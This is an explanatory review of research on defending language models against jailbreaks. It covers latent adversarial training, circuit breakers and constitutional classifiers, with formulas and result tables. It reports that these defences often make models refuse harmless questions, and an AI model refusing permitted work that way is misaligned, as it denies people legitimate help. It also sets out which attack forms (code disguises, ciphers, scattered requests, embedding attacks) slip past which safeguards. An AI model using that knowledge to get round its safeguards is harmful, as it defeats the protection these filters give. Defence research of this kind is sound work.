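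Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model computes a hidden number u for how harmful a request looks, and refuses when u is above 0.5. A plain request for a bomb recipe scores 0.9. The developer's search over suffixes never gets u below 0.7, so ordinary adversarial training finds no failure to correct. Nobody thinks of translating the request into a little-used language, which would lower u to 0.4 and get an answer. Training against an adversary that can lower u directly, by up to 0.6, could cover this attack without anyone having thought of it. The adversary sets u to 0.3, the model complies, and training teaches the later layers to refuse at 0.3 as well. The translated request then fails too. But the model may now refuse a harmless question that scores 0.35, and an attack that lowers u to 0.1 still works.

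No chatbot user can set the perturbation u, and Casper and colleagues state that they are not trying to defend against an attacker with access to the hidden layers. The perturbation stands in for inputs that nobody has thought of. They reason that the space of inputs is enormous, while the hidden layers describe an input using a much smaller set of concepts, so failures that are hard to find by searching inputs may be easier to find by searching representations. Some of the representations searched correspond to no possible input, but the team accepts this waste in order to cover failures that the developer would otherwise miss. To limit it, they keep each perturbed value within the range that undisturbed values take in the same batch.

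In the variation bound, Dai and colleagues' penalty lowers V, the distance an attacker can move the features. Latent adversarial training acts, roughly speaking, on σ instead, by making the output less sensitive to such movement near the training examples. It needs no list of attacks, but it assumes that an unseen attack moves the representation by no more than ε from a point covered in training. Casper and colleagues found ε hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it.

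### Three experiments without a jailbreak

The experiments covered two kinds of unforeseen failure: attacks held out of training, and trojans, which are hidden triggers in the input that make a model misbehave. In each experiment, the team planted trojans by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data, then fine-tuned it on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random perturbations of the hidden layer.

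The best result came from ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 18 held-out attacks from a later version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. Casper and colleagues varied ε, saved models at several points in training, and plotted each model's accuracy on unaltered images against its accuracy on attacked ones. The best models on this plot form a curve, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off between the two accuracies. Latent adversarial training increased this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, adding 1.68 units for every unit that ordinary training added. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a small patch on the image, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by a natural feature of the picture.

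With text, the advantage almost disappeared. The team trained a classifier to spot descriptions of people being injured and tested it on misleading examples that people had written by hand. The extra gain in area was 1.1% for the held-out attacks and 1.0% for trojans, which could easily be noise. The gain may have been so small because the two methods had far more in common than in the image experiment. Ordinary adversarial training altered the words' embeddings, which are already numbers inside the model, because a search can't change the words themselves by small amounts. Latent training altered the third of 24 hidden layers.

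The last experiment used Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023. The team trained it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts with eight trojans mixed in, then trained it further on desirable texts alone and measured how much of the rest it forgot. On a dataset called BeaverTails, latent training removed undesirable text better than ordinary adversarial training did, but removed trojans less well. On a dataset from Anthropic, latent training removed the same trojans better, and no method was clearly better at removing undesirable text.

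Under certain settings, all three kinds of fine-tuning strengthened a trojan in Llama 2, even though the clean data never contained its trigger. In the image experiment, most runs of ordinary adversarial training made the classifier more vulnerable to the held-out attacks. A developer who can't test for a failure can't tell whether training has reduced it or made it worse.

None of these experiments included a jailbreak. Casper and colleagues also describe latent training as less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and harder to set up. The results depend on which layer is perturbed, and the researchers chose it by trying several and looking for high clean and robust performance. A developer worried about unknown attacks would have to choose the layer using known ones.

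### Perturbations that imitate a jailbreak

Casper and colleagues use perturbations that simply raise the training loss, while later versions target the model's refusals. Targeted latent adversarial training, also from 2024, searches for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful response most probable, and trains the model to refuse despite it. ReFAT (refusal-feature adversarial training) avoids the search by using the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. It shifts the hidden states for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones, which tends to switch off refusal.

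Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) refine this approach in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. They call their training attack-agnostic because it simulates jailbreaks using only pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They restrict the push to the hidden values that differ most consistently between the two. They also report that the training makes harmless but dangerous-looking requests resemble harmful ones inside the model, which then refuses them. To correct this while the model is in use, a simple classifier checks the hidden states for such requests, and the system shifts their representations back towards those of ordinary requests. A jailbreak that fooled the classifier would presumably be shifted in the same way, making the model less likely to refuse it.

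Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that these methods still train against too narrow a set of failures. One perturbation tends to produce one kind of misbehaviour, often direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks may elicit harmful content as role-play, a computer program or text in another language. Their method learns many perturbations at once, v₁ to v_K, and adds them at an early layer. For each v_k, it measures the average shift c_k that the perturbation causes at a deeper layer over a batch of harmful prompts. It then chooses the perturbations to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are these shifts.

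The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is large when the columns are long and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 give a nuclear norm of 6 if they are at right angles, but only about 4.2 if they point the same way. The search therefore favours perturbations that change the model's behaviour a lot and differently from one another. It doesn't need a harmful response as a target. The perturbations it found produced role-play, code, other languages and direct compliance.

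Chen and colleagues compared five training methods on three small open models. The table shows the results for four of the methods on Llama 3 8B, including DAT, Hu and colleagues' method. The attack scores come from StrongREJECT, a judge that grades how harmful and useful each response is.

| Llama 3 8B | No defence | Targeted latent training | ReFAT | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
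| GCG (score, lower is safer) | 29.79 | 4.54 | 5.66 | 3.33 | 2.15 |
| TAP | 21.20 | 7.82 | 9.09 | 7.67 | 6.28 |
| FewShot | 12.16 | 6.75 | 8.21 | 6.84 | 7.48 |
| CodeChameleon | 22.34 | 19.24 | 18.73 | 18.96 | 8.32 |
| *Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused (%)* | 9.97 | 38.44 | 29.87 | 27.43 | 19.52 |

All four methods gave substantial protection against GCG and TAP, although none of them trained on either attack. The three older methods hardly affected CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks. The target-free method cut CodeChameleon's score by more than half, probably because some of its perturbations had led the model to answer in code during training. An experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B supports this explanation. Training with the 64 most dissimilar perturbations worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with one targeted perturbation.

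Both kinds of training also made models refuse more harmless requests. Targeted latent training nearly quadrupled refusals of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, and the target-free method roughly doubled them. The target-free figure may understate the problem, because Chen and colleagues' training data included 1,000 other harmless prompts from OR-Bench. On Mistral 7B the increase was smaller in percentage points, from 1.21% to 4.15%, but three of the four older methods refused less than that. Chen and colleagues also say that every method in this family, including theirs, adds something to the hidden state and so explores only states near those that plain requests produce. Training may therefore miss attacks that produce more distant states, such as the one that brings u down to 0.1 in the made-up example.

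Latent training may also concentrate a model's refusals in fewer directions within its hidden states. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured how the hidden states of Llama 2 7B differ between harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in these differences after latent adversarial training, compared with about 54% in the standard model. They then removed each model's own refusal direction, which requires access to the weights. The latently trained model still refused 16.9% of the test requests, the standard model 20.4%, and a model with adversarial training on embeddings 38.1%. The margins of error for the two lower figures overlap, so the result is stronger evidence that latent training didn't help than that it did harm. The latently trained model did somewhat better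 when the refusal directions came from other models.

### Circuit breakers

Latent adversarial training still relies on the model refusing. Zou and colleagues wanted to make the model unable to produce the harmful answer, however an attacker got past the refusal. Their main technique is representation rerouting, usually known as circuit breakers.

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues obtained from an uncensored language model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous. Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so the team added refusals to its retain set to preserve that behaviour. They also trained on harmful answers with the requests removed, because they needed to change the internal states that occur only after refusal has failed.

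Let r(x) be the original model's representation of a text x, and r′(x) the representation in the model under training. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x))).

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Training turns the new representation away from the old one until they are at right angles, and the maximum with 0 removes any reward for turning further. The later layers should then find little in the representation that helps them continue the harmful text. On retained text, the loss is the distance between the two representations,

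L_r = ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖,

which is zero when nothing has changed.

The total loss is c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with weights that change over training. At step t out of T,

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T.

For Llama 3, the team used α = 10 and T = 150. The weights start at 10 for rerouting and 0 for retaining, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and finish at 5 each. Training therefore mainly breaks up the harmful representations at first, then gives more weight to limiting side effects. The rerouting loss applies at layers 10 and 20, and the whole procedure takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

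A model with circuit breakers still refuses many harmful requests in the ordinary way. When it fails to refuse, its output tends to become incoherent. In an example from *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), such a model responds to a request for a blog post promoting self-harm with "I am a harm. It that very extremely extremely extremely", followed by stray words and punctuation.

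Zou and colleagues tested two models with no attack and under nine attacks. In the table below, prefilling means the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker changes the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, which nobody can do by typing.

| Attack success rate (%) | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
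| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding-space | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| *MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10)* | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| *Open LLM (knowledge and reasoning)* | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| *Harmless WildChat requests refused* | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

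Circuit breakers protected against a much wider range of attacks than R2D2 did. R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack it was trained on, but attacks succeeded against it 31.7% of the time on average, and it scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. Circuit breakers barely changed the capability scores. Refusals rose modestly on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, although Llama 3 refused 31 of 500 harmless requests, up from 11.

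The method also worked on models that accept images or call software tools. In a model that accepts images, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of adversarially altered images from 91.0% to 14.3%. When the attacker could force a model to begin a tool call, circuit breakers reduced the share of harmful requests it complied with from 82% to 14%.

### Is harmful output the same inside, whatever the prompt?

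The argument that circuit breakers are attack-agnostic is based on how a model represents harmful output. A model writes a harmful answer one token at a time, and its hidden layers have to represent what it is writing at every step. Many different prompts might lead to the recipe for a nerve agent, but the recipe will be much the same each time, and Zou and colleagues argue that the representations behind it will be too. A developer who disrupts these representations therefore doesn't need to anticipate the prompts, only to cover the harmful outputs, which they regard as a well-defined set. The defence also has many chances to interrupt, because an attacker has to keep the model producing the harmful answer through many steps.

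An experiment in the circuit breakers paper supports the idea that harmful output has a recognisable internal form. A small classifier, trained on the same two datasets, read the model's unaltered representations, and the response was stopped whenever it flagged a token. Averaged over five conditions on Mistral 7B, the attack success rate fell from 80.6% to 14.3% with the classifier, compared with 11.2% with circuit breakers. The attackers were not trying to evade the classifier, so this shows only that harmful output can be recognised when nobody is trying to disguise its internal form.

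In another experiment, the team divided the harmful data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection depended largely on how similar the test category was to the training category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime carried over less well than training on broad ones. Developers therefore still have to list the harms they want to prevent, even though they don't have to list the attacks.

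Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *HARC*. They located two directions in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, one associated with harmful content and one with refusal, and measured both signals during successful jailbreaks. While the model was reading the prompt, the attacks affected these signals differently. DAN, a role-play attack, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal active. PAIR did the reverse, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both. Once the model was writing its answer, the hidden states for DAN and PAIR clustered with those for ordinary harmful answers, as Zou and colleagues' argument predicts. Those for CodeAttack formed a separate group, with weaker signals of both kinds.

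The claim seems to hold for several attacks in ordinary language, but much less well for code. Attack results on the same model fit this pattern. Circuit breakers cut PAIR's success rate from 47.0% to 11.7% and that of PAP, the persuasion attack, from 65.5% to 3.5%, but they cut CodeAttack's only from 35.0% to 27.7%. One possible reason is that a harmful program is a different output from a harmful paragraph, so the attacker has changed the form of the harmful output as well as the form of the prompt.

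Circuit breakers also worked less well on another model. Across four attacks, they cut the average attack success rate from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Better settings for Qwen might narrow the gap, but a developer can't assume that a defence that worked on Llama will work on other models.

### Did known attacks shape the defence?

Nasr and colleagues dispute the label. They discuss circuit breakers and two defences against prompt injection under the heading of training against existing attacks, and state that all three generate adversarial examples and train on them. This doesn't match the published recipe for circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues got their training data by asking a language model for harmful requests and answers, and their description of it mentions no jailbreaks.

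However, Zou and colleagues did use known attacks to choose the method's settings. They tested the settings on fixed attack cases from the validation part of HarmBench, the benchmark they also used for the final evaluation, so the attacks in those cases were not strictly unseen. There are only a few settings, such as the value of α and the layers to act on, so they can't hold much information about any particular attack. Still, they could work better against the kinds of attack in HarmBench than against other kinds.

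Prefilling is a slightly different case because the training set includes harmful answers with no request in front of them. A model under a prefilling attack is in much the same position, partway into a harmful answer, so the low success rates for prefilling may be less surprising than those for GCG. On balance, circuit breakers are much closer to attack-agnostic than R2D2 but don't meet the strict definition, because jailbreaks were used in tuning, though not in training.

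### Two results of 100%

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the embedding-space evaluation of Zou and colleagues' two circuit-breaker models with an improved attack. The attack succeeded on 100% of the requests for both models, compared with 15.7% and 9.6% in the original paper. A hand check of 20 sampled responses found one false positive, but other responses to the same request had succeeded.

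Zou and colleagues had already called embedding-space attacks an unrealistically strong threat model, and Schwinn and Geisler agree for proprietary systems, whose users can only send text. The result therefore has little direct bearing on hosted chatbots, but it matters more for open models. Schwinn and Geisler also stress that the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers, since the same attack succeeded every time on three models without them. Zou and colleagues described circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but the training had evidently only made that ability harder to reach.

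Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers with text prompts and adapted the attack to the defence, so the objection about realism doesn't apply. The attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the result doesn't show how circuit breakers would fare against someone with a few dozen attempts and no expertise. But it rules out the stronger reading of the original argument, that no prompt can help an attacker because the defence acts on the output. Some prompts led to harmful answers without tripping the circuit breakers, so the representations must depend on the prompt to some extent.

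There were earlier signs of this. By the time Schwinn and Geisler wrote, other evaluators had started to find hand-written jailbreaks that worked. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and Chua and colleagues note that attacks spread over several turns get past even strong defences of this type.

### Broken answers to harmless questions

It is reasonable for a defended model to answer an attack with nonsense, but not a harmless question. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often defended models gave degenerate answers to harmless OR-Bench prompts. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 8B did so 77% of the time and Mistral 7B 22.1%. Counting refusals would miss this, because a garbled answer contains no refusal phrase.

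The 77% seems to conflict with the 6.2% in Zou and colleagues' own test, where they also checked for incoherent text. The difference is probably because OR-Bench's prompts sound dangerous, while most of WildChat's do not. Someone who uses the model for recipes and essays might never notice the circuit breakers, but a toxicologist or a crime writer would often trigger them.

*AnchorRep* also proposes a defence against attacks developed on one model and reused on another. Wertheizer and colleagues found that, within a family of similar models, GCG attacks transfer more successfully between models that organise their internal representations alike. They therefore train the defended model to organise its representations of harmful prompts differently from a second, fixed model. Additional losses are meant to steer harmful prompts towards refusal and keep the representations of harmless ones unchanged.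 The training uses 30 harmful prompts and no attacks, although the team seems to have chosen the second model by comparing how much each candidate reduced attack success.

On 2,000 GCG prompts, nearly all of them developed on other models, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 1.1% on five defended models. The largest drop was on Mistral, from 36%. The defended models gave no garbled answers, and their refusals on OR-Bench rose by at most 7.7 percentage points. Wertheizer and colleagues checked the defended models' remaining jailbreaks by hand and removed those with nothing usable in them. This would favour the defence if they checked the undefended models less strictly.

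In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues train the harm signal and the refusal signal to switch on together, both when the model reads a harmful prompt and when it begins a harmful answer. If either signal survives an attack, the model should still refuse. Average attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. CodeAttack was again the exception, with success rates of 29.0% and 34.0%, because training can't strengthen a signal that is barely present.

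In the same comparison, RepBend, a related method that bends harmful representations away from their usual course, had the lowest average attack success rate on Qwen, at 1.9%. But it also refused every harmless prompt in both over-refusal tests.

Neither successor is secure against a determined attacker. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of their method. They found that someone with the model's weights could undo the defence by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. Wertheizer and colleagues ran five attacks directly against their defended models. Success rates fell in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model, and rose in none. Embedding-space attacks still worked between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models. TAP, which only rewords the request, succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3 with the defence and 50% without it.

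## Can a filter that looks for harm stop unfamiliar attacks?

Circuit breakers are designed to disrupt the internal representations behind a harmful answer. A filter can instead check the answer and block it without information about how the attacker obtained it. A trick that works on the main model may fail on the filter, because the filter only produces a score and doesn't carry out the user's instructions.

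Much of the public evidence on this idea comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that defeat the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain such as chemical weapons. They reason that a person without expertise trying to build such a weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions and could not check them. A jailbreak that works on only one question in ten would therefore be of little use to that person.

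### From written rules to a classifier

The method starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which content is harmful and which is harmless. The chemical-weapons version prohibits help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. It permits many other topics, including cooking, household products and high-school chemistry. The permitted list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting, so that the classifier learns to detect content about chemical weapons rather than wrongdoing in general.

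Including examples of the permitted topics improved robustness by over 40%. These harmless examples help to stop attacks because a classifier that can distinguish a cleaning product from a weapon raises fewer false alarms. Developers set the alarm threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate, so they can then make the classifier more sensitive.

A version of Claude without refusal training writes prompts that cover all the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second stage creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and putting them in different settings. Nobody has to collect real conversations about weapons, and a developer who changes the rules can generate a new training set to match.

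The input classifier is a language model that reads the prompt and completes a sentence stating whether the conversation is harmful. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and gives a score after every token, so the system can cut off an answer midway. Training it takes some care, because each example has only one label, y, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 otherwise. At each token t, the classifier has to estimate the probability p_t that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. The loss adds up the errors in these estimates over all the tokens. Sharma and colleagues define the estimate as

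p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, …, s_t),

where s_t is the score at token t and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training.

If the scores at three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. The maximum reflects how the filter works in use, since once a system has stopped an answer at 0.7, a lower score at the next token can't undo the stop. Training on the maximum from the start would be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive any correction. The gradual switch gives every token some correction early on.

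### What the training knows about attacks

The rules describe harm, but the training data also contain a lot of information about attacks. Some of the variations in the second stage rewrite the examples in the style of known jailbreaks. For an early prototype, the team also used automated red teaming, in which they gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and asked it to invent new attacks.

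The input classifier also learns to block any attempt to set up a code between the user and the model. This rule had to target the form of the attack because the output classifier cannot detect harm in an answer written in that code. Constitutional Classifiers are therefore only partly attack-agnostic, unlike detectors trained without any jailbreaks.

The later classifiers, which produced the best-known results, were trained without the examples from automated red teaming, because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the prohibited categories and interfered with training. They were still trained on the other variations, and adding more kinds of variation generally made them more robust. This suggests that training on many forms of harm helped the classifiers, and that they didn't just learn the definition of harm and apply it everywhere.

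### Ten thousand synthetic attacks

To test the later classifiers, Sharma and colleagues disguised ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined techniques from published research, Anthropic's own testing, and a library of ciphers, translations and rewordings. They dropped any attempt that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safeguards. Some of the disguises also appeared in the training data, so they assembled a subset of 5,681 attempts that used only techniques absent from training. These included some entirely new jailbreaks and some designed specifically to get past filters.

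Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) blocked 14% of the attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with them. Sharma and colleagues describe these attempts as held out, but the figures seem to cover the whole collection, including techniques that appeared in the classifiers' training data. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports success rates of 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them across 10,000 prompts.

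The overall figure still limits how badly the classifiers could have done on the unfamiliar techniques. A 4.4% success rate on 10,000 prompts means about 440 successes. If the 5,681 held-out attempts are part of the 10,000, the classifiers blocked at least 92% of them, because even if all 440 successes were held-out attempts, the success rate on those attempts would be about 7.7%.

Two features of the test probably make the classifiers look more effective than they are. First, the team chose the alarm thresholds that caught the most attempts in this same dataset, within limits on false alarms. With only two thresholds to choose, though, there was little room for overfitting. Second, the attempts were fixed in advance, so no one revised a failed attempt based on how the classifiers responded.

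The output classifiers did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the output classifier reads answers, and an answer about making a chemical weapon can look much the same even when the prompt that produced it is unfamiliar. This explanation fits the argument for filtering by content. Second, the held-out attempts seemed more likely to impair the main model, and the team thinks its muddled answers may have looked more suspicious. This explanation is less encouraging, because a better jailbreak would leave the model's answers intact.

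A filter can also stop an answer too late. In a separate check on 10,000 answers, Sharma and colleagues cut off each answer at the token where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

The classifiers had little effect on ordinary users. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is within the margin of error. Chemists would have been refused more often. The classifiers blocked 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer questions at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that small models aren't good enough at advanced chemistry.

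### What human attackers found

Before that test, Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack the early prototype, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. About 183 of them actively took part. They knew how the system was structured, and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total.

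None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak. A question counted as answered if the response had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. By that standard, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none contained answers to all ten. When full detail was required, no report contained answers to more than five, and the most successful participant got answers to six across all their reports. One report had appeared to contain answers to all ten, but its attack relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the output.

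In many of the best reports, attackers reworded the questions until they sounded harmless, or drew out very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think this mainly exploited the scoring, and that many high-scoring answers would have had little practical use. That may be true of the long answers, but a real attacker would reword questions too. The successful attacks did not include well-known universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful request in plain view, so the classifiers did at least force people to hide what they were asking for.

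The team used the best participant's results to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder someone following a 50-step process. They assumed that a full answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. With full answers throughout, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With the classifiers in place, they assumed that 60% of answers would be full and the rest half-detailed. The chance of completing each step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 is 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million.

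The calculation shows why a filter that misses some harmful content could still be worth having, but the size of the reduction depends on the assumptions that steps are independent and that each gets only one try. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that someone whose reaction fails can ask the model what went wrong and try again.

The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks nearly half of all traffic will stop many attacks by accident. The team therefore replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against several versions of the system to see how robust a more selective filter would be. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. An improved version refused only about 1.74% of traffic and did even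 better. But the participants had never attacked the improved version, so replaying their prompts was a much easier test than a new round of attacks would have been.

In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic put classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content online for a week and challenged people to get past them on eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking them. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. The successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing incriminating words with innocent ones.

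The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They got immediate automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the strategies were familiar, and the training had covered some of them. Several of the strategies worked because they made harm hard to detect in the text a classifier was checking, not because the classifiers had never seen a cipher.

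### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to an assumption in the original design. One classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, so the system worked only if the harm was visible in the prompt or the answer when read separately. Attackers found that they could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, so that the input classifier saw nothing to flag. They could also have the model answer in metaphors or substitute names that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt, which the output classifier never saw.

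CodeAttack may have got past circuit breakers for a similar reason, by changing the form of the harmful output.

Disguises of this kind tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA's hardest set. Under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. This loss matters to an attacker who wants reliable instructions, but Cunningham and colleagues take the gap between the two figures as a sign that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

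Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the answer with the prompt in view. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well in this role. The team then ran new bounty programmes to test it. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers with at least half the normal detail to more than five of eight questions. The table gives the number of serious vulnerabilities found in four systems. The ranges in the fourth column are 95% intervals for the true rate, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate.

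| System | Queries by attackers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% range) | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) | 0.036 | 27.8 |
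| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the original design, but there were so few that the difference could easily be luck. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well about one time in four. The two systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

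Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the original design worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one vulnerability in the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find. This also suggests an improvement, but it is even weaker evidence. Probably the best reason to expect an improvement is that an answer in metaphors is much easier to recognise as harmful when the classifier also sees the prompt that defines them.

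The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so the team next put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier reads all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about 10%, to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the smaller classifier doesn't block conversations itself. In the bounty programme, no single jailbreak got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

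In a footnote, however, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Even after 569,000 queries, the bounty programme had made the system look more secure than it was. A low rate of discovery among paid volunteers shows how hard jailbreaks are for people like them to find, and some attackers will be more skilled.

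### A second opinion from inside the model

The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal representations. The main model already calculates these while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

The probe has to learn from whole conversations with a single label each, as the original output classifier did, and this creates a difficulty. Two conversations may open identically, with only one of them turning harmful later. An ordinary loss would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to smooth out isolated spikes. They then weight the loss at each position t by

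w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ),

where z_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions k in the conversation, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. A position with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation is heavily penalised.

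When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, an exchange classifier also reads the conversation. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. On a fixed set of about 7,000 human attacks, this pair did better than two text classifiers combined. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, though the probe and classifier had learnt from much the same data. Wording that misleads one is therefore less likely to mislead the other.

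Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, but no strategy that worked on all eight questions. But these results come from the same kind of bounty programme that had missed the experts' jailbreaks. The upper end of the range for this system, 28 per million queries, is also above the measured rate for the original design.

The refusal rate is better supported because it comes from a month of real traffic. In a trial on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the original paper, but their own rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't be due to the probe or to reading the question and answer together. The new design clearly cut computation to about a thirtieth of the original's without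 a noticeable loss of protection.

### Filters on current models

Anthropic now relies on filters to decide who may use its strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that everyone can use Fable because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Only approved organisations can use Mythos. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system usually passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing. In Anthropic's tests of the original Fable 5 on cybersecurity tasks, these handovers reduced its performance to roughly the level of the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

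The first serious public test came within days of Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards and had it identify a number of software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same code.

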